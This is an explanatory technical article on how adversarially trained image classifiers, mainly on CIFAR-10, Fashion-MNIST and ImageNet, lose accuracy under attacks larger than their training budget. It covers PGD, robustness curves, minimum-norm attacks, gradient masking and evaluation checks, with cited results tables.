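# Adversarially trained image classifiers under attacks larger than their training budget

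## Training budgets, test budgets and the robustness curve

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A network that classifies ordinary photographs well will often fail on a photograph that someone has altered very slightly to mislead it. Such an alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, state the assumption behind the term, which is that the original label is still correct because the change is small. This assumption is safe for changes nobody can see but becomes doubtful as the changes grow.

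The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the developer perturbs the training images to raise the network's loss and then trains the network on them. The training budget, ε_train, is the maximum size of these perturbations. The test budget, ε_test, is the maximum size the evaluator allows when testing the trained network. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them within ε_test. Evaluators commonly set ε_test equal to ε_train, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

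### The size of a perturbation

To a computer, a colour picture is a list of numbers. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes on which much of this research relies, measure 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each of them as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that values run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ is then a list of 3,072 changes, and a norm is a rule that turns the list into a single size. Two norms dominate:

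‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δ_j|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The ℓ∞ norm counts only the largest single change, so a budget of ε means that the attacker cannot alter any individual pixel by more than ε (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so many small changes add up.

A budget of 8/255 under ℓ∞ lets every colour value move up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. A red value of 3 can rise to 11 but fall only to 0, because colour values can't be negative. Papers usually write "per pixel" when they mean "per colour value". Risse and colleagues trace the customary CIFAR-10 budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to these 8-bit colour channels, but know of no stated reason for choosing those numbers. The custom has lasted. *Failure Cases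 Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) lists 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2 among its "common experimental settings".

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 allow very different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 size √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. But the ℓ2 budget would also let an attacker change a single colour value by 128 levels. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives inequalities between the norms which imply that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞ for a picture of d values. At the same ε, an ℓ∞ attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to an ℓ2 attacker and many more, so the size of a budget means little without its norm.

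### PGD and adversarial training

The attack that most of this work uses, in training and in testing, is projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs the loss L(θ, x, y), a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives the correct class y of picture x a low probability. Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. PGD holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the picture: one number per colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the step in a form equivalent to this one:

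x_next = clip( x_now + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_now, y)) )

The attacker uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving every value up by the step size η where the sign is positive and down by η where it is negative. For a small step, the loss changes by about the sum of g_j·δ_j, where g_j is the gradient entry for value j and δ_j is the change to that value. The ℓ∞ norm limits each δ_j separately to between −η and η, so the sum is largest when every δ_j has size η and the same sign as g_j. This holds even where g_j is small, because a smaller change to one pixel does not allow a larger change to another.

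Clipping then returns the picture to the allowed set. In the example of the red value of 120, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2, the attack might start from a random point at 125. A positive gradient moves the value to 127. Another would move it to 129, one level too far, so clipping brings it back to 128. If the gradient then turns negative, the next step moves the value to 126. All the other values in the picture are updated in the same way at the same time, and a second clip keeps them within the valid range of 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps to train their CIFAR-10 network. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* uses ten steps of 2/255, enough for a value to cross the whole range from 112 to 128.

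PGD searches for perturbations that raise the loss, but it can miss the strongest ones. To check how much it misses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers concluded that much better perturbations are hard to find with gradient-based methods, though they acknowledged that isolated ones may exist.

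Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Its objective is a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε_train of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the developer runs PGD to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies taking the weight gradient at the inner maximum, but only if the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Neural networks with the usual activation functions are not smooth, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the practical justification is that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way at 8/255 correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the same budget.

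### From breaking distances to a curve

A single percentage at a single budget says little about what happens at the next budget up. For that one needs the breaking distance of each image, meaning the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify it:

r(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which the network's answer on x + δ differs from y

An image the network already gets wrong has a breaking distance r(x) of zero. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the robustness curve as the share of images with r(x) > ε at each budget ε, so the curve starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed such curves in 2019, and Risse and colleagues plotted the share of errors, so their curves rise with ε rather than fall.

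Suppose two networks, A and B, were both adversarially trained at 8/255, and ten test images have the following breaking distances, in units of 1/255 and sorted from smallest to largest. The numbers are invented.

Network A: 0, 3, 5, 9, 9, 10, 11, 13, 18, 26

Network B: 0, 3, 5, 17, 19, 20, 22, 25, 30, 34

Reading off the curve is a matter of counting the images whose distance exceeds the budget.

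| Test budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 90% | 90% |
| 4/255 | 80% | 80% |
| 8/255 (training budget) | 70% | 70% |
| 12/255 | 30% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 20% | 70% |
| 32/255 | 0% | 10% |

An evaluation at or below 8/255 cannot distinguish the two networks. At 12/255, one has lost more than half of its robust accuracy and the other has lost none. Carlini and colleagues mention average breaking distance as another common measure of robustness, and it does distinguish the networks. It equals the area under the curve, which is 10.4/255 for A and 17.5/255 for B.

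Accuracy never rises in either column as the budget grows, and it could not do so for any real network. Every perturbation that fits within 8/255 also fits within 12/255, so an image that can be broken within the smaller budget can also be broken within the larger one. Measured accuracy can rise, however, because PGD may miss a perturbation that exists. Even at a fixed budget, the estimate depends on the number of steps. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty. If measured accuracy rises with the budget, the attack has missed perturbations at the larger budget. The checklist of Carlini and colleagues therefore includes a test that attack success strictly increases with the budget. This is stricter than necessary, since success can legitimately stay level, as it does for network B between 8/255 and 16/255. Minimum-norm attacks,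 which search for the smallest perturbation that breaks an image, have the same one-sided error because they can overestimate its size but never underestimate it.

Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey. A classifier has to give all these identical pictures the same label, so its true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10% on this part of the curve.

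Adversarial training guarantees little about accuracy between the training budget and that far end. Because the curve cannot rise, 70% accuracy at 8/255 means at least 70% at every smaller budget and at most 70% at every larger one, with no minimum at larger budgets. The training objective does not set a minimum there either, because its inner maximum covers only perturbations within ε_train, and the network's answers outside that region are not counted. Training usually still produces some resistance beyond the budget, because the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident at the edge of the region, and a confident answer seldom flips one level further out. But the objective does not penalise network A for having four of its ten images within three levels of the edge.

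Risse and colleagues plotted robustness curves on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) for networks trained adversarially with an added penalty meant to widen the margins around images. Both curves change slope at roughly the training budget. They cautiously read the bend as a possible sign of overfitting to one threshold, because a training procedure can reach a low error at its chosen budget by moving the decision boundaries to just beyond it. They point to the bend in only two of the four datasets in that plot, so a bend at the training budget is not a general rule.

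Robust accuracy can fall steeply when an attack exceeds the training budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, with a loss split evenly between clean and perturbed images. Its robust accuracy was 72.98% at 0.1 and 8.35% at 0.2. A second copy, trained at 0.2, reached 68.24% at 0.2, so most of the images could still be classified at that attack size, and the first copy's drop has to do with its smaller training budget. The second copy also did slightly better at 0.1 (75.26%), though its clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower. These results come from one compact architecture on one easy dataset, and other networks may not fall as fast.

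Curves of different networks can also cross. On CIFAR-10, Risse and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network scored 62% at 1/255, compared with 57% for a network trained with a different robust loss, but at 8/255 it scored 8%, compared with 27% for the other network.

### Three ways for an attack to grow

So far, every pixel's budget has grown by the same factor. This uniform scaling is the only kind of growth that the robustness curve describes completely. The effect of raising the budget from 8/255 to 16/255, for example, is the change in the curve's height between those two points.

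An attacker may instead have a larger budget for some pixels than for others, such as 16/255 on the object and 8/255 on the background. A budget map gives each pixel j a limit b_j on how much it can change. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the geometry for a picture of only two values, where equal ℓ∞ budgets allow a square around the original and unequal ones a rectangle. The robustness curve gives only a range for accuracy under such an attack. The rectangle contains the 8/255 square and lies within the 16/255 square, so network A's accuracy would be between 20% and 70%. The exact figure depends on which pixels have the larger budget and how heavily the network relies on them.

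An attacker can also make the attack harder without increasing the budget, by selecting the weakest images. If only the five weakest images are submitted to network A at the old budget of 8/255, two survive. Robust accuracy is then 40% instead of 70%, although every image's breaking distance is unchanged. With only the three weakest, it would be zero. Such a figure can therefore be interpreted only if the report also states how strongly the evaluation favours weak images, which is called the attack weighting, α. In *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?*, Zeng, Zhu and colleagues (2020) judge weakness by the network's confidence in the correct class relative to its confidence in the most likely wrong class. With their weighting, the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network dropped from 53.38% to 19.78%.

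Researchers use "non-uniform" for both budget maps and attack weighting, which obscures this difference. Liu and colleagues use the term for different limits on different input values. So do Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, which uses malware, credit and spam data, where an attacker can alter some features freely and others not at all. Zeng and colleagues use it for an attacker who concentrates on vulnerable images, and in their experiments the limit on each image's perturbation does not change.

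## How to measure accuracy beyond the training budget

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which in practice rules it out for large networks. Evaluators therefore attack the network and count the images it still classifies correctly. This is harder to do well beyond the training budget, because settings that work at 8/255 can make an attack too weak at 32/255, which overstates the network's accuracy.

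### Fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks such as PGD, which search within a chosen ε, from minimum-norm attacks, which estimate the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. One run of a fixed-budget attack measures accuracy at a single ε, so the evaluator has to rerun it at other budgets to plot accuracy against ε. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve in one run, because accuracy at each ε is the fraction of images whose estimated smallest perturbation is larger than ε.

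A fixed-budget attack can also be used to measure distances. Dong and colleagues run a binary search on ε for each image. For a search between 0 and 32/255, the evaluator first attacks at 16/255, then at 8/255 if that succeeded or 24/255 if it failed. Five runs narrow the distance to an interval of 1/255. The search is reliable only if an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. PGD does not always meet this condition. If it fails at 16/255 but would succeed at a smaller budget, the search continues in the wrong half.

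Minimum-norm attacks avoid the repeated runs by changing the budget as they go. Scionis and colleagues built one, called APGD_min, out of Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It gets its first guess at the distance by treating the network as linear near the image. Suppose the correct class leads the best wrong class by a margin m, and g_j is the rate at which that margin changes with colour value j. Moving every value by ε in the worst direction lowers a linear margin by ε · Σ|g_j|, so the margin reaches zero at

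ε₀ = m / Σ|g_j|

With a margin of 2 and a sum of 50, the estimate is 0.04, or about 10/255. The attack then takes gradient steps and clips the image to the current radius, as PGD does. It shrinks the radius towards the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far whenever it succeeds, and expands it whenever it fails. These adjustments get smaller during the run, and at set checkpoints the attack halves its step size and restarts from the best perturbation it has found.

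The usual fixed-budget test is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence: two versions of Auto-PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB and a random-search attack called Square. Scionis and colleagues counted the queries it uses, meaning forward and backward passes through the network. Under ℓ∞, it used between 192 and 6,691 queries on the 13 networks they kept for testing, with more robust networks requiring more. This gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against attack budget, whereas their own combinations of minimum-norm attacks use at most 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries for the entire curve.

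### Why every measured curve is an upper bound

Missing a perturbation that would fool the network can only raise the measured accuracy, so both kinds of attack give an upper bound on the true curve. The size of the error depends on the budget. If a perturbation of 9/255 is enough to break an image but the attack needs 14/255, that image makes the curve too high from 9/255 up to 14/255. It causes no error at 8/255 or 16/255, so an evaluation that reports only those two budgets would not reveal the problem.

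Because no attack can make a network look weaker than it is, evaluators can combine attacks by keeping the smallest distance any of them finds for each image. Scionis and colleagues call the resulting curve the attack frontier. Adding an attack can lower the frontier but never raise it. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks across four norms. Three of them work under ℓ∞ (APGD_min, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) and the primal-dual method PDPGD). Each attack ran for up to 500 steps. They also aimed the attacks at each of the nine wrong classes the network rated most likely, and restarted those that allow it from five random points. Any wrong answer counted as a success, so the target class only guided the search.

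Running the full pool on every new network would take a lot of computation, so the researchers used 17 networks to select ensembles that need fewer queries. Their algorithm repeatedly adds the block of queries that offers the largest improvement per query, measured by the area under the robustness curve (AUREC). An attack's score is the area it removes from the rectangle of constant clean accuracy, divided by the area that the frontier removes. For the invented network A of the previous section, clean accuracy is 90% and the curve reaches zero at 26/255, so the rectangle has an area of 23.4/255. The area under the true curve is 10.4/255, so the true curve removes 13/255. An attack that overestimated some distances and measured an area of 11.7/255 would remove the remaining 11.7/255 of the rectangle, and so would score 11.7/13, or 90%.

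On the 13 networks not used for selection, the 12,000-query ensembles scored at least as high as AutoAttack on 12 under ℓ2 and on 10 under ℓ∞. This comparison is slightly unfair to AutoAttack because the researchers had to draw its curve by joining ten measured points with straight lines. Wherever the true curve dips below these lines, they overstate the area under it and make AutoAttack look weaker than it is. At the standard ℓ∞ budgets (8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet), AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Under ℓ2 it was weaker by an average of 1.5 points. At an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, one ImageNet network had 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

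Scionis and colleagues suggest using the one-sided error to save work. They would reject a new network if its curve after 4,000 queries already lies below an established network's curve after 12,000. Further queries can only lower the new network's curve, but the established network's curve is also an upper bound, so the ranking is only right if that bound is reasonably tight.

### Steps, restarts and three checks

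PGD with T steps of size η can move a colour value at most T·η from where it starts. Ten steps of 2/255, a common setting at a budget of 8/255, can cover 20/255. If the evaluator raises the budget to 32/255 without changing the steps, an attack that starts from the original picture can't reach the outer 12/255 of the budget. Measured accuracy would then stay level from 20/255 onwards, however fragile the network was. Random starts only partly solve this, because a value that starts at −32/255 can rise only to −12/255. Crossing the full range from −ε to +ε takes at least 2ε/η steps. With steps of 2/255, that is 8 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 32 steps at 32/255.

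The evaluator can instead enlarge the step along with the budget. Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used 40 steps of ε/10 in *DRIFT*, which cover a distance of 4ε at any budget. But the gradient describes the loss only near the current image, so a step that was short enough at 8/255 may overshoot when it is four times as long. The evaluator therefore usually has to add steps as well, until extra steps no longer lower the accuracy.

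Three checks catch many of these mistakes:

- Accuracy must never rise with the budget.
- It must reach zero at a large enough budget.
- It must not move when the evaluator adds steps or restarts.

Scionis and colleagues trace the argument for testing at several budgets to the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, who warn that a network tested at only one budget can appear robust when the attack has merely failed.

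The first check, that accuracy does not rise with ε, is informative only for fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm curve always passes, because raising ε cannot increase the number of distances above ε. A fixed-budget curve also passes if the evaluator counts an image as broken at every budget above the smallest one that broke it. This is the correct way to compute the final curve, but it hides any rise in the raw results, so the evaluator needs to check those first.

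The second check is whether accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. With a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, so true robust accuracy is zero for every network that can give more than one answer. Real networks reach zero at much smaller budgets. Dong and colleagues evaluated eight CIFAR-10 models, seven of them with some defence, and accuracy against iterative attacks fell to zero in all eight as the budget grew. A curve that levels off well above zero usually means that the attack has stopped working.

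The third check needs a second plot, with the budget fixed and the number of steps on the horizontal axis. Dong and colleagues publish such plots alongside their robustness curves to show how many steps each defence withstands, but the plots also show whether accuracy has stopped changing as the number of steps increases.

### Gradient masking and attacks that do not fit the defence

Adding attack steps does not help if the gradient points the wrong way. Gradient masking is a defect that makes gradient attacks fail even though perturbations that cause misclassification exist. It can arise from a non-differentiable component, from randomness, or from training itself, as with some networks trained on single-step attacks. Djilani and colleagues describe an experiment by Papernot and colleagues in which adversarial training with small perturbations masked the gradient. A black-box attack, which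 unlike a white-box attack does not use the target's weights or gradients, got around the masking by doubling the perturbation budget.

Compressing each picture with JPEG before classifying it is a simple example of a non-differentiable defence. Guesmi and Shafique tested it on ImageNet at an attack budget of 4/255, with a network that scored 44.97% on clean pictures after compression. PGD computed on the network without the compression step only reduced accuracy to 41.27%. Accuracy fell to zero under an attack that ran the compression in the forward pass and replaced it with a simple differentiable function when computing gradients.

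Randomness in a defence can produce even larger errors. One of the CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. At 8/255, its accuracy was 79.7% against NES, a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from the network's output probabilities, and 23.5% against a white-box iterative attack that averaged gradients over the noise. The median breaking distance was 0.293 with NES and 0.018 with the white-box attack, so NES overestimated it by a factor of at least sixteen.

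DRIFT is a randomised defence, and its published results show how wrong an accuracy curve can be beyond the usual attack budgets. Guesmi and Shafique place four small trained filters in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier and pick one at random for each image. Training makes the filters' gradients differ, so a perturbation computed through one filter transfers poorly to the others. The classifier keeps its original weights, so this is not an adversarially trained network in the usual sense. The table gives DRIFT's accuracy with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, as the classifier. The unaware attacker knows the classifier but not the filters. The aware attacker averages gradients over 5, 10 or 20 random draws of the filter at each step.

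| Test budget | Unaware attack | Aware, 5 draws | Aware, 10 draws | Aware, 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 76.13% | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% |
| 4/255 | 74.66% | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 68.25% | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |
| 16/255 | 62.96% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 20/255 | 58.62% | not reported | not reported | not reported |

The accuracies in the unaware column, which fall slowly to 58.62% at 20/255, are upper bounds, according to Guesmi and Shafique, and the other columns show that these bounds are loose. Since robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, accuracy at 20/255 can be no higher than the 18.47% measured at 8/255, as long as the two tests used comparable images. That limit could fall further, because going from 10 to 20 draws lowered the accuracy at 8/255 by another 6.34 points.

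Guesmi and Shafique tested for gradient masking. They compared the computed gradients with small measured changes in the loss and found close agreement, and a plot of the loss around an image was smooth. These tests show that the gradients are accurate once averaged over enough draws (128 for the plot), but not that an attack with 5 draws has converged. Another of their experiments shows how little the unaware attack measures. On a different classifier, ResNet-v2, the full version of the filters scored 76.19% against unaware PGD, and a version trained without the terms that push gradients apart scored 75.66%. Against aware PGD, the full version scored 53.78% and the other scored 3.70%.

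Djilani and colleagues also found that most black-box attacks gained little from a larger budget against an adversarially trained network. They ran 13 such attacks on two ResNet50 ImageNet classifiers, one with standard training and one with adversarial training. At 4/255, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.84% of images against the adversarially trained network, Square on about 16%, and each of the other black-box attacks on less than 5%. At 16/255, only Square, SignFlip (which flips the signs of randomly chosen parts of a perturbation) and TREMBA (which combines a substitute network with queries to the target) exceeded 20%. The paper gives conflicting results for these three. In one passage Square reaches 79% at 16/255, but in another TREMBA is the only attack to exceed 30%.

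AutoAttack had already broken more images at a quarter of the budget than each of the other ten attacks, so their results are evidence more about the attacks than about the network. Nine of the 13 attacks compute their perturbations on a substitute network. The substitute had standard training, and its gradients line up poorly with those of an adversarially trained target, so a larger budget mostly moves the image further in an unhelpful direction. Changing the substitutes, and so the direction, helped more. Against a strongly defended transformer at 4/255, BASES, an attack that also queries the target, succeeded on 1.26% of images with standard substitutes and on 12.55% once the researchers added robust ones.

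These attacks would also have passed the third check. When Djilani and colleagues gave MI-FGSM, a substitute-based attack with momentum, five times as many iterations, its success rate against the adversarially trained network rose only from 10.52% to 12.67%. An attack's success rate can level off while the network's measured accuracy is still far too high. Evaluators therefore need to vary the kind of attack as well as the number of iterations, and to include at least one attack that does not rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues include no such attack in their pool, and they acknowledge that the pool cannot fairly evaluate defences that mask gradients.

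### Crossing curves and unstable rankings

Even when the curves are reliable, which of two defences is more accurate can depend on the test budget. Dong and colleagues compared standard PGD-based adversarial training with TRADES, a variant that penalises the difference between a network's predictions on clean and perturbed images. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Under white-box attacks, TRADES was more accurate at a test budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), but standard adversarial training was more accurate at 0.15 (about 38/255).

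The usual summary figures don't show this crossing. At 8/255, TRADES scored 56.8% under an iterative attack and standard adversarial training scored 48.3%. Their median breaking distances under the same attack were 0.037 and 0.030, so TRADES led on both measures. However, Dong and colleagues used the same number of iterations at every budget, and the attack may have been less thorough against one network than the other at 0.15 (about 38/255). The crossing is good evidence that a ranking at 8/255 need not hold at 38/255, but weaker evidence that standard adversarial training is really better there.

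Scionis and colleagues looked for the same effect in 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences, using 1,000 images for each. In one of the ℓ2 crossings they found, a network that Maini and colleagues trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations together scores 58.9% at the standard budget of 0.5, while one that Wang and colleagues trained against only ℓ∞ perturbations scores 70.3%. The order reverses at larger budgets, and the first network has slightly more area under its whole curve. Under ℓ∞, they report only one pair that reverses beyond the standard budget, both ImageNet networks.

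They then ranked all the defences by AutoAttack accuracy at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Under ℓ∞, all 10 ImageNet defences moved by at least two. The tested budgets lie on both sides of the standard one, so not all of this movement happens under larger attacks. Rankings can also exaggerate small differences in accuracy. At 8/255, one image out of 1,000 separates the top two CIFAR-10 defences, and at the largest budgets, where most defences approach zero accuracy, a handful of images can reorder several of them. The two-place shifts among 10 ImageNet defences are therefore easier to dismiss than the five-place shifts among 20 CIFAR-10 defences.

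Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index (DOI) to rank defences without choosing a budget. For each image, they take the largest breaking distance that any defence in the pool achieves, and they treat these distances as the results of an ideal network. A defence's DOI is the area under its curve divided by the area under the ideal network's curve. If the invented networks A and B of the previous section were the whole pool, and their distances referred to the same ten images in the same order, B would be the ideal network because it does at least as well as A on every image. B would then have a DOI of 100%, and A would have 10.4/17.5, or 59%.

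The index depends on the pool. If we added a third network that was worse than B on nine images but had a distance of 40/255 on the image that both A and B misclassify, the ideal area would grow from 17.5/255 to 21.5/255, and B's DOI would fall to 81% even though B had not changed. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed pool so that later scores remain comparable.

The DOI also gives equal weight to equal stretches of budget, so it can rank defences differently from accuracy at 8/255. A CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues is third at that budget under ℓ∞, with 66.7% accuracy against 67.9% for the leader, but has the highest DOI, 87.7% against 83.8%. Its accuracy must therefore be higher at some other budgets, but the DOI can't be used to tell which. Someone who expects attacks of 16/255 still needs the accuracy at 16/255. The ranking also depends on the norm, and the same network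 is 16th of 20 by DOI under ℓ2.

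## What happens when every pixel's budget grows equally

When every pixel's budget grows by the same factor (uniform scaling), robust accuracy falls on every dataset discussed here, abruptly in some cases and gradually in others.

### A steep fall on Fashion-MNIST

Durgule measured the steep fall on Fashion-MNIST in a small network. It has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and a third layer that turns their output into ten class scores. The table compares versions trained at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 with one trained only on clean pictures. The test attack took 20 PGD steps, each a quarter of the test budget, from each of three random starting points. A picture counted as correct only if all three attempts failed.

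| Training | Clean | Test budget 0.1 | Test budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Budget 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Budget 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The network trained at 0.1 loses 13 points of accuracy as the attack budget grows from 0 to 0.1, and another 65 points as it grows from 0.1 to 0.2. That is about 0.5 points per 1/255 of extra budget within the training budget and about 2.5 points beyond it. The network trained at 0.2 loses only 7 points between 0.1 and 0.2.

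This difference was hard to predict from the average loss inside the smaller budget. Durgule ran a PGD attack at 0.1 on 3,000 pictures per network, all of which the network classified correctly when clean, and recorded the loss at every step. After the last step, the mean losses of the two adversarially trained networks were 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at 0.2 differ by 60 points.

However, the study tested only two budgets, so its results don't show whether accuracy collapsed at 0.11 or declined evenly up to 0.2.

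### A gradual decline on CIFAR-10

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) used more closely spaced budgets. It compared twelve ways of training PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10, and attacked each trained network at 3, 5, 9, 13 and 17/255. The table gives accuracy under PGD for seven of the twelve methods. The clean figures are averages from a separate set of results for the same methods.

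| Training method | Clean | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37% | 70.50% | 63.10% | 45.94% | 30.32% | 16.96% |
| TRADES | 78.45% | 69.05% | 61.16% | 45.87% | 32.59% | 20.05% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 68.97% | 62.72% | 43.97% | 28.45% | 14.17% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 69.08% | 61.35% | 44.31% | 27.94% | 14.21% |
| FGSM-RS | 82.61% | 71.76% | 62.72% | 41.89% | 24.40% | 10.64% |
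| ATAS | 87.25% | 74.26% | 60.83% | 36.61% | 16.59% | 6.21% |
| FGSM | 83.80% | 0.19% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.04% |

The paper's default training budget is 8/255, and it gives no other for these networks. It separately reports 50.60% accuracy for PGD training at that budget under a ten-step attack at 8/255, which fits between the 63.10% at 5/255 and the 45.94% at 9/255. The three smallest test budgets are therefore within or just above the training budget, and 17/255 is slightly more than twice as large.

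The PGD-trained network loses 3.0 points per additional 1/255 up to 3/255, 3.7 from 3/255 to 5/255, 4.3 from 5/255 to 9/255, 3.9 from 9/255 to 13/255 and 3.3 from 13/255 to 17/255. The decline is fastest around the training budget of 8/255 and slows afterwards, but the differences are too small for a reader to infer that budget from them.

The true curve is probably lower, especially at larger budgets. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduces the same kind of network to 46.15% accuracy, more than four percentage points below the ten-step PGD figure. Teymourian and colleagues do not say how many PGD steps they used in the five-budget comparison. If they used the same ten steps of 2/255 as in training, the attack could not have moved a pixel all the way from −17/255 to +17/255 at the 17/255 budget.

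### Cheaper training and the far end of the curve

Ten-step PGD is expensive to train with, because every batch of pictures needs eleven forward and eleven backward passes through the network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the ten steps with a single step of full length:

x_adv = x + ε_train · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Single-step adversarial training needs two forward and two backward passes. Its variants include FGSM-RS, which starts from a random point near the image, and N-FGSM, which starts from a larger random displacement. Two other variants adapt the step size: ATAS to the size of each image's past gradients, and SORA to how sharply the loss surface bends.

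Which variant looks best depends on the test budget. ATAS has the highest accuracy of all twelve methods at 3/255 but the lowest at 17/255 of any network that has not collapsed completely. Across the nine single-step methods that worked, the order at 17/255 is the reverse of the order in clean accuracy, except for two pairs of neighbours less than 0.2 points apart. Much of the apparent improvement against attacks far outside the budget is therefore gained by giving up accuracy on clean pictures. PGD training makes a better trade than N-FGSM, with practically the same clean accuracy and 2.75 points higher accuracy at 17/255.

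Part of the trade may arise because some of these methods move pixels further in training than their nominal budget. N-FGSM shifts each colour value by a random amount of up to 16 levels either way, then adds a step of 8 levels in the direction that raises the loss, without clipping the total back to 8. The total change in that direction ranges from −8 to 24 levels and exceeds 8 half the time. SORA uses random noise of up to 8 levels and a random step of up to 16, also without clipping to the budget. On CIFAR-10 it used the maximum step range for nearly all of training, so about half of its changes exceed 8 levels too. Both networks have therefore trained on changes of 13 or 17 levels in individual pixels, but not on a worst-case attack that moves every pixel that far.

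Teymourian and colleagues argue that SORA adapts better than other methods to different attack budgets, but the evidence under PGD is weak. At 13/255 SORA leads the other single-step methods by 0.14 points, and at 17/255 N-FGSM is ahead by 0.04. TRADES has a clearer advantage. It is level with PGD training at 9/255 and three points ahead at 17/255. Dong and colleagues found that standard adversarial training was ahead of TRADES at about 38/255, which doesn't conflict with this result because the order could reverse between 17/255 and 38/255.

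### Catastrophic overfitting

The network trained with plain FGSM scores 0.04% under PGD at 5/255 but 91.33% under FGSM at the same budget, which is higher than its accuracy on clean images. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes very resistant to the single-step attack used in training but loses almost all resistance to multi-step attacks.

The FGSM results alone reveal the problem. As the budget grows from 3/255 to 17/255, accuracy under FGSM is 38.17%, 91.33%, 58.07%, 49.33% and 41.18%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, so it is at most 38.17% at 5/255, even though accuracy under FGSM is higher there. An evaluator who skipped 3/255 and used only FGSM would have ranked this network first among the twelve at every remaining budget, including 17/255, where the PGD-trained network scores 31.47%.

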